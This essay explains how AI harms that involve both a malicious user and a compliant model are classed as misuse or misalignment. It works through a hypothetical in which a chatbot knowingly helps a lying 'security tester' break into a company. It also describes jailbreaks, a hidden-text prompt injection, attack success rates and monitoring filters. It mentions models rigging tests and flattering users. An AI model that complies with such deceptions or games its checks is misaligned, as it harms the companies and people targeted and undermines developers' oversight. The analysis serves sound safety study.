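# How AI harms with both human and model causes are classified as misuse or misalignment

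## Misuse, misalignment and the harms that fit both

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often classify them by cause. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against its developer's intent. Misalignment means that an AI system acts on goals or learned tendencies that its developer did not intend. Many cases clearly fit one category. For example, a fraudster who uses a voice-cloning tool to impersonate someone's daughter is misusing it, while a coding assistant that rigs its own tests without being asked is misaligned.

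Other cases fit both categories. For example, a person asks a chatbot for help with a crime, and the chatbot helps, even though its developer trained it to refuse such requests. This is a mixed-cause harm, because the person's intent to do harm and the model's behaviour both contributed. Some writers classify such cases as misuse, some count them as alignment failures as well, and some would give up the distinction.

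### From accidents to misalignment

Dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents was already the prevailing approach in 2019, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI*. In their account, misuse occurs when people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

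Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both terms focus attention on the last step of a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They suggested that it may be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off. They pointed to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

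Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions, without any single actor intending it. One of their examples involves no AI malfunction. If AI helped some states track other states' missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its deterrent might strike first in a crisis, and the fighting need not involve AI. They offered structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents. The Uber case helps show why, because it is both an accident and a structural failure, and the categories therefore overlapped from the beginning.

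"Accident" stayed in use for some years. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the word for the unpredictable failures of fragile machine-learning systems. Researchers also argued over whether the word excuses negligent developers, as in the discussion under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by a large Google DeepMind group that included Dafoe, instead lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

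Two terms now cover what one used to, and which one applies depends on what information the system had. A mistake is a harm that no user asked for and that the system lacked the information to foresee. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out by overloading it. Under the old scheme it was enough to ask whether the behaviour was unintended, but the newer one also requires finding out what information the system had, which is much harder to establish for a neural network than for an engineer.

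"Misalignment" is also ambiguous. In the broad sense, it covers any goal or learned tendency that the developer did not intend. One example is sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to flatter their users, even when that means giving them false or harmful information. Calling this misalignment doesn't require assuming that the model wants anything. In the narrow sense, a misaligned system pursues a goal of its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use this sense in *Misalignment or misuse?*, which discusses future systems at least as capable as people in all areas. Their worry rests on instrumental convergence: power and resources help with almost any final goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire them.

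A model that a stranger can talk into helping with a burglary might have an unintended tendency but no goal of its own. It would then be misaligned in the broad sense but not the narrow one, so the choice of definition can decide how a case is classified before anyone has looked at the facts. In this section, "misalignment" has the broad sense unless qualified.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

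A model refuses when it declines a request that its developer has ruled out. It learns to do this in the later part of training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the usual training sequence in its classification of attacks on AI systems. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This gives the model a wide range of capabilities and tendencies, some of which the developer does not want.

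The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of conversations in which people have written ideal answers. Next, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model towards answers that score well with the reward model. The chat model's tendencies to help and to refuse both come from these stages, because the examples and comparisons can favour a useful answer to a question about cooking and a polite refusal to a question about nerve gas.

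Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests does not delete the capabilities it learned earlier. NIST describes attackers who target this fine-tuning to recover harmful capabilities, and Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous capability outright has so far proved elusive.

The developer also asks for two things that can conflict. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under the document, Claude should avoid serious harm, but an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one. Anthropic acknowledges in it that training is difficult and that the models' behaviour may not always match the document. A developer can therefore state an intention in public and still release a model that departs from it.

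A model can fail to refuse in more than one way. In a plain failure, someone openly asks for something the developer has ruled out, and the model supplies it because its training did not cover the request or did not work. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The user might wrap the request in a role-play, or break up a forbidden word so that the model does not recognise it. A model might refuse the blunt version of a request every time and still grant a disguised one. Shah and colleagues treat the two problems separately, saying that a developer who teaches a model not to fulfil harmful requests must then also make it resistant to jailbreaks.

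Prompt injection is something else again, although people often confuse it with jailbreaking, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Here a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the instructions turn the model against its own user. Suppose that a woman asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and that the page contains a line of invisible text telling the assistant to forward her e-mail to a stranger. The attack can work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw that NIST compares to the one behind decades of attacks on databases. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses the bare term more loosely, for user input that overrides a developer's instructions too, so the confusion is not only among amateurs.)

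For assigning causes, the user's role is the main difference between jailbreaks and prompt injections. The user is the wrongdoer in a jailbreak but a victim in a prompt injection, where the wrongdoer may never have opened the chatbot. Developers train models to resist both. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), methods for training models to resist attacks kept improving in 2025, and the success rate of prompt injections fell.

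### Aligned with whom

Call a model "aligned" and the sentence is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred experts guided, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It then adds that these may be the intentions of developers, of users, of specific communities or of society as a whole, depending on the context. Whoever fills that blank is the alignment target: whoever or whatever the system is meant to serve. (Usage varies here too. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) the phrase stands for the behaviour one wants from the system. The same survey found that alignment research frequently leaves the target population underdefined.)

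*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) was an early attempt to specify whose goals an AI system is aligned with. It separates direct alignment, with the goals of the system's operator, from social alignment, with the goals of everyone the system affects. In one of its examples, a recommendation model was built to maximise engagement on a social network. The model was directly aligned because it did what its maker intended, but socially misaligned because it also polarised society.

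Two parties are too few to describe a commercial chatbot, because the company that trains the model and the person who uses it are strangers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts four: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. It lists ways a system can favour one party at the expense of another. A developer might use the assistant to manipulate the user, a user might use it to dominate other people, or the system might favour the user at the developer's expense. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes up a more recent version of the four-party view by Gabriel and Keeling, who analyse alignment through the relationship between each pair of parties.

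A user might ask for working malware and get it from a model whose developer trained it to refuse. The model was aligned if the target is what the user wanted, but misaligned if the target is what the developer intended. Much of the apparent disagreement about such cases may come from people assuming different targets without saying so.

Definitions that treat the designer and the user as one party hide this. As a first approximation, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system aligned if it tries to do what its "designers/users" want. This works in the scenario that mostly concerns them, where a few people control an extremely powerful system and the designer and the user may well want the same thing. They argue that catastrophic misuse in that scenario seems to require a fairly well aligned system, since nobody can carry out a plan with a machine that does not follow it. But the designer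 and the user of a jailbroken chatbot want opposite things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the same difficulty with "malfunction", which it defines as a failure to operate as intended by the developer or the user. A chatbot that obeys a criminal has malfunctioned by the developer's standard but not by the user's.

Defining misalignment as a departure from the developer's intent does not settle the classification either, because the developer wants the model to serve users. Askell and colleagues call the people on whose behalf Claude should act "principals", including the businesses that build products on it and the users of those products. Claude should give weight to their instructions, up to a limit. To say that a model went against its developer's intent, one has to know where that limit lay for the request, given the information the model had.

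### A false security tester

The example from here on is penetration testing, in which companies hire specialists to attack their own networks and find the weaknesses before a criminal does. This work is legitimate, and a developer may well want a model to help with it. The technical steps can be the same as those of a real intrusion. The difference is that the company has given permission, in a contract that is not part of the chat.

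A user falsely tells a chatbot that he is a security tester and that a company has authorised him to test its network. The model helps him find a vulnerable server and write code to break into it, and he steals the company's customer records. The developer had trained the model to help authorised testers and refuse people who want to break into other people's systems. The story has three variants.

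1. The model recognised the lie. The reasoning that it generated before its answer includes the conclusion that the man has no authorisation, and it helped him anyway.
2. The model could have recognised the lie. Earlier in the conversation the man had asked how much the company might pay to get its data back, which is an odd thing for a tester to want to know. The model had that message available and did not connect it with the claim.
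3. The model had no means of recognising the lie. The man's story was consistent, his documents looked right, and the model had no way of contacting the company.

"Recognised" here means that the model's processing represented the claim as false, and does not imply consciousness. It can be difficult to check whether this happened. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that researchers do not know how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects its internal computations, so an investigator with only the transcript could mistake the first variant for the second.

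The man's intent, his lie and the company's loss are the same throughout, and only the model's part varies. Askell and colleagues attribute most foreseeable unsafe behaviour by AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge (including of the context), or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. These faults are very different, and a developer could have trained away only some of them.

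Anyone classifying the case must first decide what a jailbreak is. The false claim looks like one, since the man designed it to get help he would not otherwise have had. But the model's developer did not train it to refuse authorised testers, and *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, lists claims of authority separately from jailbreaks and prompt injections. The blame falls mainly on the man if a jailbreak resembles a con that fools a competent employee, but the model and the people who trained it share the blame if a jailbreak exposes a gap in what the model learned.

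People who record AI incidents use the term for events in which an AI system is implicated in harm or, under some definitions, near harm. Some of them use a causal taxonomy, which sorts risks or incidents by what caused them rather than by the harm that resulted. If the taxonomy allows only one cause per incident, the theft of the customer records must be attributed to either a person or an AI system, and the other cause is not counted.

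Those counts matter to the debate over which danger comes first. A common view is that misuse is already happening, while misalignment is mostly a future problem. Whether the record supports that view depends partly on how many cases like the false tester's it includes, and on whether they were counted as misuse or misalignment.

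## Classifying a jailbreak as misuse

The simplest way to classify the false security tester's theft is by who intended it. The man did, and nothing in the story suggests that the model had its own aim. On this view, a successful jailbreak is misuse, however badly the model behaved.

Besides blame, there are practical reasons to classify the theft as misuse. It depended on the man, since the model would not have attacked the company unprompted, but he could have tried another model if this one had been unavailable. Shah and colleagues point out that if only some developers protect their systems, an adversary can switch to a less secure one. If the model refuses, he can also reword the request or open a new account, whereas a model that gets a drug dose wrong isn't trying to get past its developer. Societies also have long experience with people who intend harm. Laws and police forces work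 partly by making crimes harder to commit and partly by deterring people, and the prospect of prison might have deterred the man.

Comparing jailbreaks with fine-tuning also supports calling them misuse. Someone who has a copy of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Shah and colleagues count modifying a system to cause harm as misuse, along with asking it for help. It would be odd to fault a model for not refusing after someone has removed its refusals, and a jailbreak does something similar with words. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a jailbreak leaves the model as its developer released it.

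In this section, "misalignment" has the broad sense unless qualified.

### Google DeepMind's definitions

Shah and colleagues give the most developed version of this view in section 4 of their paper. They group harms by structural features, such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subject, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, because harms in the same group should respond to similar mitigations. A developer tries to keep malicious people away from dangerous capabilities by vetting users, monitoring their requests and guarding the model's weights. Stopping a malicious AI system requires good oversight during training and, in case that fails, precautions like those an organisation takes against an employee it does not trust.

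They define misuse as harm that the user intends, and misalignment as harm that the system "knowingly" causes against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" much more broadly than usual. Their more exact definition is that a system's behaviour is misaligned if it produces harmful outputs for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. The model need not be able to put this factor into words. It is enough that researchers could detect it by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.

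One of their examples is a system that rejects too many loan applications from a minority group because part of the model changes its evaluation based on the applicant's protected status. The system isn't planning or hiding anything, but the reason for the harm is inside it. An *extrinsic* reason is in the system's surroundings. For example, if an AI system jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the harm depends on a fact the system didn't have. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake.

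They divide intrinsic reasons into faulty inputs to training, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward, and flawed "cognition", such as a false belief or an unintended goal that the model has learned. They admit the two may not be clearly separable.

### The false tester under these definitions

All three variants of the false tester's story are misuse because the man intentionally used the model to cause harm, and its developer did not want it to help thieves. Whether they are also misalignment depends on what information the model had.

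In the variant where the model recognised the lie, the harm was predictable from inside the system, and the developer would not endorse whatever made the model help anyway. Human raters might have rewarded useful replies to security questions so consistently during training that the model learned to give them regardless. Or the model might have learned to treat any stated excuse as sufficient, even one it represented as false. Either would be an intrinsic reason, so this case meets both definitions.

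The variant where the model could have recognised the lie appears to meet both as well, but it is less secure. The man's odd question about what the company might pay was in the conversation. If a probe could tell honest testers from dishonest ones in conversations like this, the relevant information was in the system, and Shah and colleagues' wide sense of knowledge would seem to cover it. (A probe can mislead here. A powerful one might make the connection itself, from pieces that the model never put together.)

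Another of their examples supports the opposite conclusion. They call it a mistake when an AI system fails to recognise sarcasm and recommends adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza. A reader could have detected the sarcasm from the text, much as the model could have drawn a conclusion from the man's question. But they attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, and a model that can't connect two messages arguably lacks a capability. So it matters whether the model recognised the warning sign and helped anyway, or never made the connection. If it never did, the case might be misuse alone, since the user's intent to cause harm rules out a mistake in their sense.

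In the variant where the model had no means of recognising the lie, the reason for the harm was extrinsic, as with the joke at the funeral, so this is misuse without an intrinsic fault in the model. This holds even though the model could have predicted that *some* people who claim to be testers are lying, because the developer could predict that too and chose to have the model help testers anyway. The developer therefore endorsed the tendency that led to the harm.

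### Examining the model alone

Shah and colleagues also claim that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, at least for specific inputs. They name two sources of misalignment, and both are properties of the system. In specification gaming, the developer's training signal rewards the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to bad results in new situations. They say that assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks, however, requires looking at the wider setting.

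The contrast holds fairly well for the false tester. An examiner with the weights and the conversation could look for signs that the model had represented the man's claim as false, but she could not tell from that evidence whether he was a thief, because an honest tester might have typed the same words.

Now suppose an honest tester typed them. The model wrongly concludes that he is lying and helps him anyway. He finds the weak server, and the company thanks him and fixes it. The model has the same fault as in the theft, but no harm results. Shah and colleagues define misalignment by outputs that cause harm, so on a literal reading this is not misalignment. Examining the model can reveal its disposition, but whether that disposition produced a misalignment harm also depends on events outside the model. The man's crime and the model's fault can each occur without the other.

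Shah and colleagues write that their list is not a categorisation and that its areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example of a mixture is a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. The person is helping to carry out the system's plan, which is the reverse of a jailbreak. For mixed cases, they suggest starting with mitigations from each area involved, and they leave mitigations for particular combinations to future work. Their two definitions also miss some harms. If a criminal trains a model to commit fraud and then commits fraud with it, he is the developer, so the fraud does not go against the developer's intent.

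The paper therefore supports calling a jailbreak misuse, but not calling it misuse *instead of* misalignment. The paper's summary diagram gives more support for an exclusive label, because it lists an adversarial user as the key driver of misuse and an adversarial AI as the key driver of misalignment. The false tester's chatbot was too compliant, not adversarial. But the biased loan system isn't adversarial either, and Shah and colleagues count it as misaligned. Their diagram fits the narrow sense of misalignment, while their definition covers the broad one. Anyone who cites the paper to show that jailbreaks are not an alignment problem is probably relying on the diagram.

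### Where refusal training belongs

Section 5 of the paper by Shah and colleagues, on misuse, covers refusal training and resistance to jailbreaks alongside user vetting and the protection of weights. The training methods do not explain why the first two are classed as misuse, since developers use the same methods for other purposes. They teach refusal with example answers and comparisons between answers, as they do much of a chat model's other behaviour. The basic defence against jailbreaks is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, train it to behave correctly on them, and repeat. The paper also recommends adversarial training for misalignment, and the researcher Richard Ngo considers this overlap an argument against the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Others argue that refusing is part of being aligned.

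Classifying a jailbreak as misuse makes more sense because refusal, in this plan, is one of several barriers between a malicious person and a model's dangerous capability. Shah and colleagues don't expect this barrier to hold by itself. They cite image classifiers, which an attacker with full access can still fool easily, despite over 9,000 papers on resistance to adversarial inputs in about a decade. If a determined attacker can break any model, then a successful jailbreak reveals little about that model's goals.

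That is a good argument for treating the hardest jailbreaks as misuse. It is weaker for the false tester, who only had to lie and, in one variant, lied to a model that recognized the lie. The label "misuse" does not record how much effort a jailbreak took, which is evidence about the model.

Measures aimed at people can prevent some misuse that retraining can't. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers of models with powerful capabilities could ask users to state what they intend to do, review the statement, and then check over time whether the users' requests match it. They compare this with the reviews that universities require for research that could also serve harmful purposes. A developer who asked to see the contract for the security test and confirmed it with the company could have stopped the false tester in all three variants. Better training could have helped only where the model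 had some evidence of the lie.

A monitor can also use evidence that the model does not have, such as the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user. If the man had asked about ransoms from the same account a week earlier, a monitor could connect that with his claim to be a tester, even though nothing in the current conversation contradicted his story. This kind of monitoring reduces users' privacy, and the developer's staff or software would have to search a great many innocent conversations.

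Like AI developers, most leading companies that make DNA to order try to stop customers from misusing their products. They use automated screening to check orders for dangerous pathogens, then review near matches manually. If a dangerous order gets through, it is natural to blame the screening rather than the machine that assembled the DNA. This comparison fits the view that a jailbreak is misuse, but only partly, because developers train chatbots to judge requests, which nobody does with a DNA synthesiser.

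### OpenAI's list of risks

OpenAI has classified the same dangers differently. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) listed three broad categories of risk:

- **Misaligned goals:** the model pursues the wrong objective. It might be misaligned, it might misunderstand the task (a user asks it to clean up her desktop and it deletes all the files), or a third party might mislead it with instructions hidden in a website.
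- **Execution errors:** the model understands the task but gets it wrong, for example by giving an incorrect dose of a medicine.
- **Harmful instructions:** the model causes harm simply by doing what a user or developer tells it to. ("Developer" here means a business that builds on OpenAI's models.)

OpenAI classified the false tester's request as a harmful instruction and prompt injection under misaligned goals. Both involve a person who intends harm, so OpenAI was evidently not sorting by human intent. The two cases differ in whether the model was doing what its user wanted. A jailbroken model does what its user wants, while a model that obeys a hidden instruction on a web page does not.

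DeepMind's definitions fit prompt injection less neatly. Shah and colleagues usually define misuse by the intent of the *user*, who is the victim here. One of their summaries refers more loosely to a "human" who deliberately uses the system to cause harm, which would include the author of the web page.

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI also called an instruction "misaligned" if it conflicted with the letter or implied intent of an instruction with higher authority. OpenAI's own basic rules had the highest authority. The false tester's *request* was misaligned by that definition, however the model responded. OpenAI told models to obey users except in certain categories, where they should refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that stays within safety limits. So although OpenAI listed the risk under the user's instruction, it also gave the model a duty to respond properly.

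*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, says the list's account of misaligned goals, the broadest of the three categories, at first left out the word "misalignment". Readers came up with reasons why the word did not belong there, but the omission was apparently a copy-editing mistake. The commentary also calls misaligned goals a "super-category" that OpenAI could usefully split up according to *why* the model is trying to do the wrong thing.

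The next change went the other way. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that mostly concerned teenagers, and mention no change to the categories of risk. Then, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found a new list of risks: third-party manipulation, failures originating with GPT, and harmful user or developer instructions. ("GPT" is what the document now calls the model, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains. Earlier editions called it "the assistant".)

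OpenAI has moved prompt injection out of misaligned goals and into a category defined by the outsider who causes it. Each new category is defined by a source of harm, so the list is now closer to sorting harms by who causes them. But OpenAI has also merged misaligned goals with execution errors. Mowshowitz objects and would prefer four categories, with these two kinds of model failure kept separate.

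His objection matters in the case of the false tester. The man's request is still a harmful user instruction in every variant. If investigators also want to record what the model did, the only category they now have is "failures originating with GPT", whether the model saw through the lie and helped anyway or overlooked a clue. A failure that a user deliberately provoked may not "originate" with the model at all. The new list makes it easier to record where an attack came from, but investigators lose detail about what was wrong with the model that gave in to it.

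### A gap in the product's defences

People who work on AI often distinguish safety, which concerns harm from a system that goes wrong by itself, from security, which concerns harm from someone who attacks it. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on AI systems takes the security perspective and sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective. These objectives include making the system unavailable, corrupting its output and extracting private information, all familiar from older kinds of computer security. For generative AI, NIST adds "misuse enablement", in which the attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use.

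A jailbreak fits this description well, whether the model recognised the lie or had no chance of doing so, because NIST's category is based on the attacker's objective rather than the model's reasons. That is reasonable for engineers who want to catalogue attacks, but it means the category can't be used to argue that the model was not at fault.

The security view offers an argument for classifying a jailbreak as misuse. The model is only one part of the product that customers use. The developer can add a filter that checks what users ask and another that checks what the model answers. If such a filter would have stopped the jailbreak without any change to the model, then the product had a gap in its defences, and we need not suppose that anything was wrong with the model's goals.

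Shah and colleagues describe several ways to build these filters. A probe on the model's activations is fast and takes little compute. A separate language model trained as a classifier takes more compute but can detect subtler patterns. A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the conversation, or pay people to review it, which is slow but may be harder to exploit. The usual advice is to combine these methods, for instance by having a small model check everything and pass uncertain cases to a larger one. When a filter detects misuse, the product might end the conversation, prompt the model to refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model.

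In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained input and output filters on examples that a language model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic later invited the public to attack a filtered model in a challenge with eight levels. Four people got through all of them, one with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question.

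The fall from 86% to 4.4% was large and happened without retraining the underlying model, so the security argument has a real basis for this kind of attack. It is harder to apply to the false tester. Anthropic's filters mainly targeted chemical, biological and similar weapons, where hardly any customer has a good reason to ask for the forbidden details. Many customers have a good reason to ask how to break into a server, so a filter that looks only at content would have to block honest testers along with the thief or let them all through.

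### What a filter leaves in place

The usual reply is that a filter hides a disposition without changing it. The model still produces the forbidden answer, and nothing blocks that answer when the filter is missing, as it is for someone who steals the weights, a customer whom the developer exempts, or an engineer who switches the filter off for a test. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so a stolen model keeps it unless the thief removes it by fine-tuning.

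The security argument would also apply to clear cases of misalignment. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access control as a second line of defence against misaligned models, including models that deliberately deceive their developers. Suppose such a model repeatedly tried to insert a hidden flaw into a company's software, and a monitor blocked every attempt. Nobody would conclude that the model's goals were fine. We can infer little about whether a model helped cause a harm from the fact that an external measure can stop it.

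Probes make the argument even harder to sustain. Shah and colleagues list probes among the tools for detecting misuse, and also use them to explain what it means for a reason to be intrinsic. If a probe on the model's activations flags the false tester as a liar, the product has a working defence. But the flag is also evidence that the information about the lie was inside the model, which the case for misalignment requires. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) already combines external classifiers with probes of this kind.

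The reply about hidden dispositions assumes that the developer wanted the *model* to refuse, which may not be true. A developer could train a model to answer every technical question and rely on filters for all refusals. If a filter then failed, the model would have behaved as intended and the fault would lie in the product's defences, as in the security view. Under OpenAI's published rules, however, the model itself should refuse, and DeepMind's plan includes both refusal training and filters. A model that recognises that the supposed tester is lying and helps him anyway has departed from what such developers intended, even if a filter blocks its answer. But if the answer is blocked, the company keeps its records and there is no harm to classify. The episode would then probably not count as misuse or misalignment under DeepMind's definitions, even though the model is no different from the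 one that helped the thief.

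## Classifying a failure to refuse as misalignment

A chatbot that recognises the false tester's lie and helps him anyway has done something its developer trained it not to do. People who call this misalignment needn't deny that the man misused the chatbot. Their claim is about the chatbot, and it takes five steps:

1. The developer intends the model to refuse certain requests.
2. The developer trains the model so that it will tend to refuse them.
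3. Someone makes such a request and the model complies, although it had the information to tell what kind of request it was.
4. The model therefore has a learned tendency that its developer did not intend.
5. Acting on such a tendency is misalignment in the broad sense.

In this section, "misalignment" has the broad sense unless qualified.

The step about training is needed, even though the definition mentions only what the developer intended, because a developer can forbid a use without expecting the model to do anything about it. If a company's terms of service forbid stalking and a customer uses the company's model to stalk someone, he has broken a rule meant for customers. The model has failed to behave as intended only if the company also tried to make it refuse to help stalkers.

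Complying once also does not show that a model tends to comply. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request once and grant it the next time. To establish a tendency, an investigator would have to repeat the request many times and vary the wording.

Opponents dispute different steps of the argument. The argument fails at the first step if the developer never wanted the model to refuse. Someone who thinks the man just fooled the model accepts that it complied, but denies that this reveals an unintended tendency. Someone who thinks alignment means serving the user rejects the definition in the last step. Some critics could accept every step and still object that the conclusion explains nothing.

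### Helpful, honest and harmless

A definition of alignment from before ChatGPT's release already included refusal. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They wrote that a harmless assistant politely refuses to help with a dangerous act such as building a bomb, and ideally recognises disguised attempts to get such help. Their standard therefore covered jailbreaks as well as open requests.

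One of their results suggests that refusal isn't entirely separate from the rest of a model's character. They gave language models a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models still often avoided harmful behaviour. This was an informal observation about much weaker models, but it is some evidence against the view that refusal is a separate safeguard developers add afterwards.

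The 2021 paper also separates alignment from security. According to its appendix, people will also want AI systems to be secure against misuse because alignment may be incomplete, and some of that security will come from outside the model. Under this distinction, the false tester exposed an alignment failure in the model and a security failure in the product around it.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept the three-part definition. It also raised the concern that such training might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that would appear in subtler settings.

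In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether aligned models stay aligned when a user searches for the worst possible input. They treated existing jailbreaks as evidence that alignment was imperfect. In one early ChatGPT jailbreak, the user claimed to be a researcher who needed examples of what a language model should never say, which is similar to the false tester's lie.

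In the paper's experiments on text, a program changed up to 30 tokens of a message to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. When these tokens came after the user's question, the better of two existing programs succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no alignment training. It succeeded 61% of the time against LLaMA and 8% against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA its developers fine-tuned to avoid toxic output.

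Carlini and colleagues warned against taking the 8% as evidence that the fine-tuning worked well. The attack programs also failed on test cases where the researchers had made sure that a working input existed, so the result may reflect weak attacks more than a robust model. Images were much easier to exploit. By adjusting a picture, the researchers could make models that accept both pictures and text produce almost any harmful output they chose.

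The phrase "adversarially aligned" implies that a model can be aligned on some inputs and misaligned on others. Vicuna may have behaved as its developers intended with ordinary users but still had weak points that a determined attacker could find.

### Where recent papers and system cards put it

Some recent papers still count harmful compliance as an alignment failure. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by the shortcoming in alignment training that each exploits. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests an automatic detector on ten "alignment failures", including jailbreaks, sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and power seeking.

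Developers' own reports on new models and their safety tests, called system cards, are less consistent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both have a chapter on alignment but put most of their refusal tests elsewhere.

| Subject of the test | Chapter in Anthropic's card | Chapter in OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
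| Openly harmful requests | Safeguards and harmlessness | Model safety |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Safeguards and harmlessness | Model safety |
| Jailbreaks | Cyber (attacks on its safeguards) | Robustness |
| Prompt injection | Agentic safety | Robustness |
| Exceeding authorised limits | Alignment | Alignment |

Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 also listed tests of safeguards separately from an alignment assessment. But the alignment chapter of the 2026 card includes a section on "cooperation with misuse". In an automated audit, Anthropic found the new model slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. Anthropic reports that the new model cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and also more readily accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify, like the false tester's.

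OpenAI distinguishes misuse from misalignment more firmly. It describes its protections against harmful cyber actions as applying "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment", and *Path to Astra* (2026) presents refusals as one layer of safeguards, alongside classifiers and the detection of abuse after the fact. Yet OpenAI's alignment training teaches the model to resist prompt injection, and the results appear under robustness. The chapter in which a result appears probably reflects who ran the test as much as any theory of what went wrong, so it is weak evidence for either classification.

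### A model that obeys its user

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines alignment in a way that seems to exclude jailbreaks altogether. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment and described the stereotypical bad case as a system working at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because it wants a world with a lot of paperclips while people want to flourish.

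A chatbot that never refused a request would instead be trying hard to do what its user wanted. If the user is the operator, then the false tester's chatbot was aligned, and the problem was that its user was a thief.

Intent alignment doesn't specify who the operator is, though. If the operator is the developer, a chatbot that recognised the lie and helped anyway probably wasn't trying to do what the operator wanted. Askell and colleagues discussed this conflict in 2021, using the example of a person who wants a bomb to use against others. The assistant is unaligned with the bomber if it refuses and with the victims if it helps. The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears, because the five steps claim only that the chatbot is misaligned with the developer.

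Researchers who worry mainly about systems like a paperclip maximiser also have a practical reason to reserve the word "misalignment" for them. A paperclip maximiser would carry on without anyone directing it, whereas a model that obeys the wrong person stops when that person does.

### An honest clerk and a con artist

One argument against classifying a chatbot's failure to refuse as misalignment is that a user may have deceived the chatbot, much as a con artist deceives a bank clerk. Suppose a con artist rings a bank, gives a customer's name, date of birth and password, and persuades an honest clerk to transfer the customer's money. Nobody would conclude that the clerk wanted to rob the customer, because she was trying to do her job and the con artist deceived her.

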